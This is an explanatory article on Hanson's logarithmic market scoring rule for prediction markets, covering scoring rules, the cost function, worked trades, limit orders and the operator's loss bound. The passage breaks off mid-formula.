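# Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule: the standard automated market maker for prediction markets

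## Prediction markets, scoring rules and the problem they left unsolved

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is a formula for running a prediction market, where people trade claims on a future event and the prices serve as forecasts. An operator using the LMSR can always quote a price on every possible outcome, even when no one else is available to trade, and knows in advance the most it can lose.

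Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set out the rule in a 2002 working paper, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, which became a journal article under the same title in 2007. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) introduced a family of "market scoring rules" and argued for the logarithmic one. The name combines betting markets, which draw a forecast from a crowd, with scoring rules, which draw one from an individual. Hanson wanted a single mechanism that could do both jobs, because each of the older methods failed where the other worked.

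### Shares and prices

Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* gives the example of a policymaker who wants to know how likely an avian flu outbreak is in 2008. The policymaker issues a security that pays $1 if an outbreak occurs that year and nothing otherwise. Such a security is a share in the outcome, and people who think they know something about avian flu can trade it.

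Suppose the share trades at 30 cents and a trader thinks the chance of an outbreak is 45%. Each share is worth 45 cents on average to that trader, so buying one brings an expected profit of 15 cents. Buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% has reason to sell, which pushes the price down. When trading subsides with the price at 30 cents, observers read it as a 30% probability.

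That reading is an interpretation, and it works best if traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings. A cautious trader stops buying before the price reaches their own estimate, and a poor one runs out of money. If exactly one of the outcomes must happen, the prices have to add up to $1 whether or not traders are risk-neutral. A bundle with one share in each outcome always pays exactly $1, so at any other total price somebody could make a riskless profit by buying or selling the bundle.

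The early record of such markets was good. By Hanson's count in 2003, the Iowa Electronic Markets, which take bets on US presidential elections, had been more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons (the 2007 article gives 591). Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, even though the official forecasters made their predictions later and knew the market prices. Eight forecasts is a small sample, and the hundreds of polls came from only a few campaigns, so they were not independent tests. Still, the results made people want such markets on more questions.

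In many markets, traders deal with one another through an order book, a list of standing offers. Other markets have a market maker, a central party that always has public offers to buy and to sell. An automated market maker is an algorithm that fills this role, using a formula to raise the price of a share as people buy it and lower the price as they sell. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people speculate on films and film stars, already used automated market makers when Hanson was writing. A human market maker normally hopes to earn a profit, but Chen and Pennock point out that the operator of a prediction market may be content to lose some money in exchange for the forecast.

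### Proper scoring rules

Scoring rules began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters who will be graded are tempted to forecast what will score well instead of what they expect. He proposed that they state a probability for each possible outcome and receive a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The average penalty ranges from 0, if every forecast is certain and correct, to 2, if every forecast is certain and wrong.

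Brier's illustration used ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for a worse score of 0.42. Under this system, forecasters who state more or less confidence than they have should expect a worse score.

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters can maximize their expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives them a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed these rules into a systematic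 way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and into a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

Two proper rules matter here. Write rᵢ for the probability a person reported for outcome i, and suppose that i is what happened. With constants aᵢ and a positive constant b, the person receives:

- under the quadratic rule, sᵢ = aᵢ + b(2rᵢ − Σₖ rₖ²), which is Brier's penalty turned into a reward;
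- under the logarithmic rule, which goes back to Good, sᵢ = aᵢ + b log rᵢ.

To see why honesty pays under the logarithmic rule, take a person who believes that the chance of rain is p and reports r. Leaving the constants aside, the expected score is

p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of the expected score with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). It is positive when r < p, zero when r = p and negative when r > p, so the expected score has a single peak at the honest report.

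Numbers make the shape easier to see. Let b be $100 and let both aᵢ be $69.31 (100 times the natural logarithm of 2), so that a report of 50% earns nothing either way. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely then faces these payments:

| Reported chance of rain | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average, for a 70% believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 60% | $18.23 | −$22.31 | $6.07 |
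| 70% | $33.65 | −$51.08 | $8.23 |
| 80% | $47.00 | −$91.63 | $5.41 |
| 90% | $58.78 | −$160.94 | −$7.14 |

Some plausible rules don't encourage honest reports. If a rule paid the probability that a person had given to whatever happened, someone who believed an event had a 0.7 chance and reported r would expect 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This increases with r, so they would maximize their expected payment by reporting r = 1 instead of 0.7.

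The logarithmic rule is unusual among rules for more than two outcomes because the reward depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, not on how the person spread the rest. Meteorologists have objected that a forecaster who put most of the probability close to the right temperature gets no credit for the near miss. The rule also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who reports a probability of zero for something that then happens, whereas Brier's penalty stops at 2. In its favour, as Hanson notes, no other rule can be used both to reward a forecaster and to grade the forecasts by likelihood, the standard statistical measure.

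Proper scoring rules also have practical problems. People dislike stating probabilities as numbers, and those who fear losses may report probabilities less extreme than they believe. Both problems have remedies, such as paying in lottery tickets to neutralise the fear of loss, and Hanson treated neither as a serious obstacle. He was worried about what happens when more than one person answers the question.

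### Where markets fail

An ordinary market needs two people who want opposite sides of the same bet at about the same time. Hanson illustrates the resulting thin-market problem with an event that only one person knows anything about, while everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody will take the other side of the bet, so the informed person cannot trade and the price never reflects that person's information.

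Finding someone to trade with gets harder as the number of questions grows, because traders also have to agree on which claims to trade. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, so two people with matching interests are unlikely to choose the same one. Leaving an offer open is also risky, because others will tend to accept it just when news has made it a bad deal for whoever made it. Chen and Pennock describe a "chicken and egg" problem, in which people stay away because others have stayed away. They add that posting an offer in a thin market gives away information with little chance of a return.

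In theory, a crowd does not entirely remove the difficulty. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions new private information gives rational people no reason to trade, because no trade can leave anyone better off in expectation. The traders must be risk-averse, earlier trading must have used up every mutually beneficial exchange of risks, and the traders must agree on how to interpret evidence, though they may still disagree about the event itself. Their willingness to trade must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows that the others accept the deal, each knows that the others know this, and so on without end.

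In their example, two traders bet each other $1 on whether an event will happen. Call them Ann, who wins if it does, and Bob, who wins if it does not. Each learns only part of a hidden signal about the event.

| Signal | How often it occurs | Chance of the event | Ann learns | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
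| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a probability of two in three. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3 and gives it one in three. Each thinks the bet is a good one, so two naive people would accept it.

Now suppose Ann and Bob each consider what the other would do. At signal 1, Bob would know that the event is 80% likely and would refuse the bet. So if Ann learned "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, she would infer that the signal was 2, where she loses three times in four, and would refuse too. By the same reasoning from the other end, Bob would refuse if he learned "4 or 5". Ann, who has learned "3 or 4", can therefore infer that Bob will accept only if the signal is 3, where the event is 50% likely. The bet she liked then has an expected value of zero, and she will decline it if she is even slightly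 risk-averse.

Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can still shift to reflect everyone's information even if nobody trades. But private information is then worth nothing to the person who has it, so nobody has a reason to look for it, and a prediction market depends on people looking for it.

People do speculate in large amounts. Hanson suggested that many are irrational, or that they bet to show off their expertise, as people do in bars. He questioned whether an operator could count on a new market to attract much more of this betting without drawing it away from existing ones. The theorem therefore describes Wall Street poorly, but it is a reason for caution when opening a market on an obscure question. It also suggests a solution, because it depends on one trader's gain being another's loss. Chen and Pennock observe that this changes when the operator is expected to lose money on average.

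### Where scoring rules fail

A scoring rule needs no counterparty, only one informed person and a patron willing to pay. But a patron who asks several people may get different answers. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. A policymaker who wants one number has no agreed way to combine these estimates.

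Averaging is the obvious method and gives 50%. The geometric pool instead multiplies the probabilities for each outcome, each raised to a weight, and rescales the products to sum to one. With equal weights it gives 49% here, almost the same as the average. The methods differ much more for two people at 1% and 50%, where the average is about 25% and the geometric pool gives about 9%.

Statisticians have tried to settle such choices by listing properties that a good method should have. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed these efforts, and Hanson drew a mostly discouraging lesson from their review. He lists three requirements:

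- events that every individual considers independent should be independent in the pooled forecast;
- pooling and then learning something new should give the same result as learning it and then pooling;
- dropping a variable before pooling should give the same result as dropping it afterwards.

Any two of these requirements, he reports, force the pooled forecast to match one person's forecast and ignore everyone else's. Dropping some of the requirements leaves usable methods. For example, Genest (1984) showed that under certain regularity conditions, the geometric pool is the only formula that meets the requirement about learning when everyone agrees on what the new data mean. Four decades later, Elkin and Pettigrew still conclude that no single method suits every occasion.

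Pooling can also undermine the honesty that scoring rules are meant to secure. Dietrich and List (2023) proved that, trivial cases aside, every pooling method can be manipulated if it respects unanimous opinions and lets no single member dictate the result. Some member can always pull the collective number towards their own view by misreporting that view. A forecaster who cares only about the payment has no motive to do this, but some forecasters may well care about the pooled figure when it will guide a decision.

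Hanson identifies a simpler underlying problem, which is that one cannot tell from a probability alone what information it is based on. Suppose two people who both started at 50% now say 70%. If they read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. If each found independent evidence, it should be about 84%. A formula that uses only the two 70% estimates cannot distinguish these cases.

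Markets have an advantage here because traders see the current price and can respond to it. In theory, rational people who share the same prior beliefs and keep hearing one another's estimates must end up agreeing. Hanson conceded that people in real conversations converge much less than this, and he based his case for markets more on their track record than on this theorem.

### One rule for one person or many

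Hanson's solution was to let people take turns using the same scoring rule. The operator posts a forecast, and anyone may replace it at any time if they agree to receive the scoring-rule payment for the new forecast and pay the previous person's score. If the outcome is i, someone who changes the forecast from r to r′ receives sᵢ(r′) − sᵢ(r), which may be negative. They cannot change the earlier forecast r, so they maximise their expected payment by maximising the expected score of r′. If they report only once and care only about expected money, they do best by reporting what they believe.

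The rain table above is an example, since its payments are exactly those for moving the forecast from 50% under a logarithmic rule with b at $100. The 70% believer can move it to 70% for an expected gain of $8.23, with only the operator on the other side. If a second person then arrives with different information, they move the forecast again and take over the obligation to pay the first. Each move amounts to buying shares in some outcomes and selling shares in others, at prices equal to the current probabilities.

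A lone expert can therefore always trade. Anyone who disagrees with the current forecast expects to profit by changing it, because the operator subsidizes the trading. There is also only one forecast at a time, which each newcomer can study before deciding whether to change it. Hanson wanted a mechanism that would work as a simple scoring rule when one person used it and as an automated market maker when many did.

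## How the logarithmic rule sets prices and charges for trades

A trader who replaces the forecast p with p′ earns the new score minus the old one. Under the logarithmic rule the constants aᵢ cancel, so if outcome i happens the trader's profit is

b ln pᵢ′ − b ln pᵢ = b ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ).

Traders gain if they raised the probability of the outcome that occurs and lose if they lowered it. For a given b, the amount depends only on the ratio of the new probability to the old. With b at $100, doubling the probability of the outcome that occurs earns $69.31, whether it went from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Traders may choose any forecast that gives every outcome a probability above zero, as Chen and Vaughan (2010) note in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*.

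When several people take turns, the scores in between also cancel, so the operator owes only the last forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score, however many people take part. Hanson called such rules "sequentially shared".

The same bets can take the form of shares. In the rain example, the trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains $33.65 if it rains and loses $51.08 if it stays dry. The trader would get the same results by paying $51.08 for 84.73 shares that each pay $1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If it rains, they pay $84.73, for a profit of $33.65. The number of shares equals the difference between the two results in dollars, and their total cost equals the loss if it stays dry.

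### The cost function

For a market with any number of outcomes, let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that the operator has sold, minus any that it has bought. The LMSR's cost function is

C(q) = b ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b).

A trade that changes the share counts from q to q′ costs the trader C(q′) − C(q). If this is negative, the operator pays the trader. The price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises as the operator sells more shares in it:

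pᵢ = ∂C/∂qᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b).

Strictly, this price applies only to a vanishingly small purchase, because buying any fraction of a share slightly raises the price of the next fraction.

Chen and Pennock derived the cost function from the scoring rule. They required the score of the current forecast to equal qᵢ − C in every outcome i, the prices to sum to one, and each price pᵢ to be the derivative of C with respect to qᵢ. With the score b ln pᵢ, the first requirement gives pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C)/b). Since the prices sum to one, summing over all outcomes gives 1 = exp(−C/b) Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b), and solving for C gives the formula above.

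It is then easy to prove that shares and scores give a trader the same profit. Taking the logarithm of the price formula and multiplying by b yields

b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q).

The same equation holds after a trade, with q′ and p′ in place of q and p. Subtracting one from the other gives

b ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ) = (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) − [C(q′) − C(q)].

The left side is the trader's profit under the scoring rule if outcome i happens. The right side is what the trader's new shares pay in that case, minus what they cost. The two sides are equal for every i, so traders can't tell from their winnings which version the operator is running.

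Adding the same number to every qᵢ leaves all the prices unchanged, so many different share counts give the same forecast. The extra shares form complete sets, each of which costs $1 and pays $1, so they don't affect the operator's profit or loss. Payments equal changes in C, so it doesn't matter that C starts above zero. In a two-outcome market with b at $100 and no shares sold, C is $69.31, although the operator hasn't collected anything.

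Share counts can be negative, as in an example from Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*, a guide for programmers, where b is 5 and the operator has bought 10 shares in outcome A and sold 4 in outcome B. The cost function is then about 4.295. Buying 5 shares in A would raise it to 4.765, so the buyer would pay 0.470, or just over 9 cents a share if the unit is a dollar. Selling 2 shares in B instead would bring in 1.861, or about 93 cents a share.

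Chen and Pennock also derived the formula by imagining a dealer who initially considers all the outcomes equally likely and whose satisfaction with wealth m is −exp(−m/b). The dealer tries only to keep expected satisfaction constant, not to make a profit. If outcome j happens, the dealer has collected C and must pay out qⱼ, so exp(−C/b) Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b) has to stay constant, which gives the LMSR. The more shares in an outcome the dealer has sold, the poorer they will be if it happens, so they charge more for further shares in it.

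The idea of replacing a counterparty with a cost function spread beyond forecasting. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the LMSR as the conceptual ancestor of the formula-based market makers that dominate decentralized finance.

### Prices, spreads and the order of trades

Each price is one term of a sum divided by the whole sum, so every price lies between 0 and 1 and the prices add up to 1. Not every proper scoring rule keeps prices in this range. Chen and Pennock's method turns the quadratic rule into a market maker whose prices change linearly as people buy. Enough buying would push one price above $1 or another below zero, so the operator has to impose limits separately.

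Conventional dealers sell for more than they pay, and the gap is the bid-ask spread. For a very small trade the LMSR has no such gap, since buyers and sellers face the same price pᵢ. Larger trades move the price as they go. With b at $100 and the price at 50%, the average prices are:

| Shares traded | Average price to buy | Average price to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 cents | 49.9 cents |
| 20 | 52.5 cents | 47.5 cents |
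| 100 | 62.0 cents | 38.0 cents |

A trader can reverse a purchase without losing money to this gap, provided no one else trades first. Buying 100 shares costs $62.01 and raises the price to 73.1%, and selling them back returns the $62.01.

A fee would create a true spread between the buying and selling prices. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) models a fee of τ as raising the purchase price from p to p/(1 − τ). With a 2% fee, a buyer who believes the chance is 70% stops buying when the price before the fee reaches 68.6%.

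The refund in the 100-share example follows from path independence. If a series of trades takes the market from q to q′ and then to q″, the traders pay [C(q′) − C(q)] + [C(q″) − C(q′)]. The C(q′) terms cancel, leaving C(q″) − C(q). Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) state in *LOPMM* that the operator collects C(q) − C(q₀) from any sequence of trades from q₀ to q. Traders therefore can't save money by splitting an order, and nobody can profit from a series of trades that returns the market to where it started. The operator needs only the current share counts and b to quote the next price.

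Rounding can break this property. Suppose that b is $100, the price is 20.1 cents, and the operator rounds every payment to the nearest cent. Before rounding, the first share costs 20.18 cents and the second 20.34 cents, so a trader who buys them separately pays 20 cents for each. If the trader then sells both at once, the operator rounds their combined value of 40.52 cents up to 41. The trader has made a cent and the market is back where it began, so a program could repeat these trades indefinitely.

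Berg and Proebsting, who ran many of these markets at Microsoft, propose a remedy in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (2009). The operator should set the number of shares first and then calculate the amount of money, rounding up what buyers pay and rounding down what sellers receive.

### A market with two traders

Take a yes-or-no question with b at $100 and an opening price of 50% for Yes. Two formulas cover any trade in Yes shares that moves the price from p to p′:

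- the number of shares bought is b[ln(p′/(1 − p′)) − ln(p/(1 − p))];
- the cost is b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

The first formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A given number of shares always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but the change in price depends on the starting price. One share moves a price of 50% by about a quarter of a percentage point, but a price of 90% by less than a tenth of a point.

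Trader 1 thinks that Yes is 70% likely and buys until the price reaches that level. This takes 84.73 shares and costs $51.08, an average of 60.3 cents each. Trader 2 considers the new price and whatever else they know, and concludes that Yes is 60% likely. Trader 2 sells 44.18 Yes shares to the operator for $28.77, an average of 65.1 cents each, and the price falls to 60%.

The operator has now collected $51.08 and paid out $28.77, which leaves $22.31 in hand. It has 40.55 Yes shares outstanding, so if the answer is Yes, it pays $40.55 and loses $18.23 overall. If the answer is No, it keeps the $22.31.

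| | Result if Yes | Result if No |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Trader 2 | −$15.42 | +$28.77 |
| Operator | −$18.23 | +$22.31 |

Each column sums to zero. The operator's results are the same as if one person had moved the price straight from 50% to 60%. In general, the operator loses b ln(final price/opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that happens. The operator can calculate the maximum loss before the market opens.

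The scoring-rule version gives Trader 2 the same results. If the answer is Yes, Trader 2 receives $18.23 from the operator for the 60% forecast and pays Trader 1 the $33.65 due on the 70% forecast, for a net loss of $15.42. If the answer is No, both scores are negative, so Trader 2 pays the operator $22.31 and collects $51.08 from Trader 1, for a net gain of $28.77.

Trader 2 did not need to own Yes shares to sell them. Such a sale is called a short sale, and the seller owes money if the answer is Yes. Berg and Proebsting found that short sales complicated their markets and suggested offering a bet against the outcome instead. Trader 2 would then buy 44.18 No shares for $15.42. The result would be the same whether the answer was Yes or No, and there would be no debt to collect.

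Trader 2's expected profit is $2.26. Each trader stopped when the price matched their belief, which is the best policy for a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment in which AI traders used an LMSR, calls this stopping point the "myopically optimal price". Traders who expect to trade again may have reason to trade differently.

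The final price of 60% is Trader 2's estimate, which they formed after seeing Trader 1's, and not an average of the two. If Trader 1 still believes the probability is 70%, they can buy again, though this puts more of their money at risk.

Traders often start with a sum of money in mind, not a target price. Berg and Proebsting list the formulas that an operator needs to serve them, which amount to the following for someone who trades shares in a single outcome at a starting price of p:

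| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| What do Q shares cost? | b ln(1 − p + p exp(Q/b)) |
| How many shares does $m buy? | b ln(1 + (exp(m/b) − 1)/p) |
| What is the price after someone spends $m? | 1 − (1 − p) exp(−m/b) |

For example, $20 spent on Yes at the opening price of 50% buys 36.66 shares and moves the price to 59.1%.

### Three outcomes

These formulas work for any number of outcomes, but with three or more, a bet on one outcome has to change the prices of several others. To find the new prices, the operator multiplies the price of each outcome i by exp(Δqᵢ/b), where Δqᵢ is the number of shares of outcome i that the trader buys, and then divides each result by their total so that the prices again sum to one. The trade costs b times the logarithm of that total.

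Suppose candidates A, B and C in an election have prices of 50%, 30% and 20%, and b is $100. An operator can open the market at these prices by pretending to have sold 91.63 shares in A, 40.55 in B and none in C. A trader then buys 50 shares in B. The multiplier for B is exp(0.5), or 1.6487, and the others are 1.

| Candidate | Old price | After multiplying | New price | Trader's profit if this candidate wins |
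|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 0.5000 | 41.9% | −$17.78 |
| B | 30.0% | 0.4946 | 41.4% | +$32.22 |
| C | 20.0% | 0.2000 | 16.7% | −$17.78 |
| Total | 100.0% | 1.1946 | 100.0% | |

The cost is 100 ln 1.1946, or $17.78. Candidate A is still two and a half times as likely as C after the trade, because the trader took no position on which of those two would do better.

To bet against C from the same starting prices, a trader could buy 50 shares in each of A and B for $41.80, or sell 50 shares in C for $8.20. Either way the new prices are 54.3%, 32.6% and 13.2%. The buyer gets $50 unless C wins, and the seller has to pay $50 if it does, so both lose $41.80 if C wins and gain $8.20 otherwise.

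Chen and Vaughan noticed that Randomized Weighted Majority, a well-known machine-learning algorithm, uses the same multiply-and-rescale formula to decide how much to trust each of several experts. The algorithm reduces an expert's weight exponentially as the expert's errors accumulate. In the market, outcomes take the place of experts, and purchases of an outcome count as evidence in its favour. Chen and Vaughan offered this connection as a partial explanation of why these markets forecast well.

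A trader who cares only about expected profit from the current trade will move all the prices to match their beliefs if they have enough money. If they don't, they may not move every price toward those beliefs. Fortnow and Sami (2012) studied this problem in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*.

Suppose candidates A, B and C all start at 33.3%, and a trader with $20 believes their chances are 60%, 35% and 5%. Shares in both A and B look cheap to the trader, but A is a much better bargain, so the trader spends everything on A. Its price rises to 45.4%, and the other two fall to 27.3%, which moves B's price further from the trader's belief. The trader would still expect another dollar to return $1.32 if spent on A and $1.28 if spent on B, so has no reason to shift money to B. Other traders would have to correct B's price.

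### Limit orders

A trader who can't watch the market all day may want to leave a limit order, an instruction such as "buy up to 100 shares, but pay no more than 70 cents". An operator can build limit orders from the same formulas. Hanson described a limit order as an amount that a trader is willing to spend to keep the price from crossing a boundary.

A trader's price limit needs a precise meaning because the price changes during the purchase. The developer of the Zocalo market software, writing for CommerceNet, distinguishes a limit on the price of the last fraction of a share from a limit on the average price. With b at $100 and a starting price of 50%, a buyer with a 70-cent limit of the first kind gets 84.73 shares and leaves the price at 70%. With the second kind, the buyer could continue until the average price reached 70 cents, which takes about 180 shares and raises the market price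 to 86%. Most prediction markets use the first kind, since few traders who set a 70-cent limit want to raise the market price to 86%.

If the price is already past the limit, or reaches it before the order is complete, the unfilled part waits in an order book. The operator then has to combine the formula with the waiting orders. Hanson sketched a method in a short 2003 note, and Chakraborty, Das and Peabody (2015) spelled out the steps for a two-outcome market in *Price Evolution in a Continuous Double Auction Prediction Market*.

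For example, suppose the price is 50% and someone has left an order to sell 30 Yes shares at 60 cents. A buyer now asks for 100 shares with a limit of 70 cents.

1. The market maker sells the buyer 40.55 shares for $22.31, which brings the price up to 60%.
2. The waiting seller supplies 30 shares at 60 cents each, for $18.00. The market maker's price stays at 60% in the meantime.
3. The market maker sells the remaining 29.45 shares for $18.69, and the price ends at 66.8%.

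The buyer gets all 100 shares for $59.00. Without the waiting order, they would have received 84.73 shares before reaching their limit.

Heidari, Lahaie and colleagues (2015) also explain the second step in terms of the cost function in *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade in Prediction Markets*. An offer to sell Yes at 60 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy No at 40 cents. The two traders can therefore jointly buy complete sets of one Yes and one No share from the market maker for $1 per set. One trader takes the Yes shares and pays 60 cents for each, and the other takes the No shares and pays 40 cents for each. Buying complete sets doesn't change the prices, so the market stays at 60% until one of the orders runs out.

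This method requires the market maker to see each order before it reaches the book. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no special access, in which the market maker posts offers like any other trader. In the example, it would offer 40.55 shares, enough to raise its price to the waiting seller's 60 cents, and charge the average price of 55.0 cents for each. Small buyers pay slightly more this way. A buyer of only 10 shares would pay $5.50 instead of the $5.12 that the cost function gives.

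With three outcomes, complete sets no longer solve the problem as simply. Suppose the price of A has just reached the limit of a waiting order to buy A, and a new trader is buying B. If they buy equal numbers of shares, one in A and the other in B, the price of A rises, because A and B without C aren't a complete set. In his note, Hanson didn't specify exactly which trades the operator should make, but suggested that finding them would probably require a numerical search.

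Heidari and colleagues set two conditions for a fair solution. No order may trade at a price worse than its limit, and the market price may not move past the limit of a waiting order without filling it. They proved that if every limit order concerns a single outcome, an LMSR operator can meet both conditions while giving traders the largest possible total gain. This can be impossible when people order overlapping bundles of outcomes.

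For instance, one trader may be waiting to buy a bundle of A and B when another places a large order for a bundle of B and C. As the second order is filled, A gets cheaper and B gets more expensive, so the price of the first bundle can fall below the first trader's limit and then rise above it again. The largest total gain may require leaving the first order unfilled, even though the first trader would have been glad to buy while the price was below the limit. Heidari and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that fills orders in small steps and lets prices exceed a limit only by a margin that the operator can make as small as they like.

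## The bound on the operator's loss and where it comes from

As in the market with two traders, the operator's loss depends only on the opening and final prices of the outcome that happens. If three trades take that price from o to p, then to r, and finally to f, the operator owes the traders a total of

b ln(p/o) + b ln(r/p) + b ln(f/r) = b ln(f/o).

The intermediate prices cancel, however many there are, so the operator loses b ln(fᵢ/oᵢ) when outcome i happens, where oᵢ is the outcome's opening price and fᵢ is its final price.

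### The most the operator can lose

The final price is always below 1, so the operator loses less than b ln(1/oᵢ). This bound is largest for the outcome with the lowest opening price, so the worst-case loss is b ln(1/min oᵢ). If the market opens with n equally likely outcomes, each price is 1/n and the formula becomes b ln n.

| Number of outcomes, equal opening prices | Worst-case loss, b = $100 |
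|---|---|
| 2 | $69.31 |
| 10 | $230.26 |
| 100 | $460.52 |
| 1,000 | $690.78 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,381.55 |

Equal opening prices give the smallest worst-case loss, because any other forecast puts at least one of the n prices below 1/n. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds $69.31 to that loss.

Traders can bring the loss as close to this limit as they like but never reach it. In a two-outcome market, a trader who pushes the price of Yes from 50% to 99% pays $391.20 for 459.51 shares, and the operator loses $68.31 if the answer is Yes. Pushing the price to 99.9% raises the loss to $69.21.

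The cost function gives the same limit. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, a 2008 paper on markets with very many outcomes, bounds the worst-case loss by the value of C before trading begins. If no shares have been sold at the start, the operator collects C(q) − C(0) and pays out qᵢ if outcome i occurs. C(q) is b times the logarithm of a sum that includes exp(qᵢ/b), so it always exceeds qᵢ. The loss, qᵢ − C(q) + C(0), is therefore less than C(0), which is b ln n, or $69.31 in a two-outcome market with b = 100.

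The operator profits if the winning outcome's price has fallen since the market opened, and this profit has no limit. If traders push Yes from 50% down to 1% and the answer is Yes, the operator gains $391.20.

### Expected loss and the price of information

Hanson also calculated an expected loss, which is easy to confuse with the worst case. Suppose the operator opens the market at its own beliefs, and traders eventually become certain of the right answer. The operator then loses b ln(1/oᵢ) if i happens, and it thinks this has probability oᵢ. Its expected loss is

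b Σᵢ oᵢ ln(1/oᵢ).

The sum is the entropy of the opening forecast, a measure of how uncertain the forecast is. For two outcomes and b at $100, the two figures are:

| Opening forecast | Worst-case loss | Expected loss if traders become certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | $69.31 | $69.31 |
| 70% / 30% | $120.40 | $61.09 |
| 90% / 10% | $230.26 | $32.51 |
| 99% / 1% | $460.52 | $5.60 |

An operator that opens at 90% expects to lose $10.54 nine times in ten and $230.26 the rest of the time, for an average of $32.51. A confident opening forecast lowers the expected loss but raises the worst-case loss.

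Hanson showed that operators minimize their expected loss by opening at their own beliefs. An operator who believes an event has a 90% chance but opens at 50% loses $69.31 whatever happens, because they pay traders to correct a forecast they already knew was poor. But an operator who opens at 90% when the true chance is 50% loses $120.40 on average. An operator with a fixed budget and little confidence in their own beliefs therefore has good reason to open with equal prices.

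Traders usually stop short of certainty. Moshrefi and colleagues calculate the operator's average loss by treating the final prices as the true probabilities, which gives

b Σᵢ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/oᵢ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final forecast from the opening one, which is zero if the two forecasts are the same and positive otherwise. So if the final forecast is right, the operator loses money on average whenever it differs from the opening one. For the move from 50% to 60%, the average loss is $2.01.

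The operator profits on average only if the opening forecast was closer to the truth than the final one, as measured by the same divergence. In the example, the operator breaks even if the true chance of Yes is about 55% and profits if it is lower, at the expense of traders who moved the price too far.

Hanson described the operator's expected loss as proportional to the entropy of the opening forecast minus that of the final forecast. This holds on average over everything traders might learn, provided the opening forecast fairly summarizes what is known at the start, but it can be wrong for a particular final forecast. If news moves a forecast from 90% to 50%, and 50% is the right probability, the operator loses $51.08 on average, even though the forecast's entropy has risen, which by Hanson's description would mean a profit.

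The average fall in entropy is the standard measure of how much information someone has supplied, so the operator pays b per nat, the unit of information when entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. One bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, costs the operator b ln 2, or $69.31 when b is $100.

Suppose the price is 50% and a trader has a weather model that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The trader moves the price to 80% or 20%, depending on the model's answer, and gains $47.00 when the model is right and loses $91.63 when it is wrong, for an average profit of $19.27. The model is worth buying if it costs less than that.

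A second trader with an equally good model, whose errors are independent of the first trader's, earns $12.65 on average by combining that model with the current price. If the second trader has the same model as the first, they earn nothing, because the price already reflects it. The operator therefore pays for the same information only once, whereas a patron who paid each forecaster by a separate scoring rule would pay for it twice.

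### Convex cost functions

Later researchers found several more general descriptions of the LMSR, and each gives its own proof of the loss bound. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2012), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, began by asking what made the LMSR a reasonable market maker. They turned the answer into five conditions that any market maker might satisfy:

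- splitting a purchase into parts does not change its total cost;
- every share has a definite price for very small trades;
- buying a bundle of shares never lowers the price of that bundle;
- nobody can buy a bundle that is certain to pay more than it costs;
- a trader with enough money can bring the prices as close as they like to their own beliefs.

They proved that the first condition requires a cost function and that the others require this function to be convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. When there is one kind of share for each outcome, the prices can then form essentially any probability forecast.

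Every such cost function has the form

C(q) = maxₚ [Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ − R(p)],

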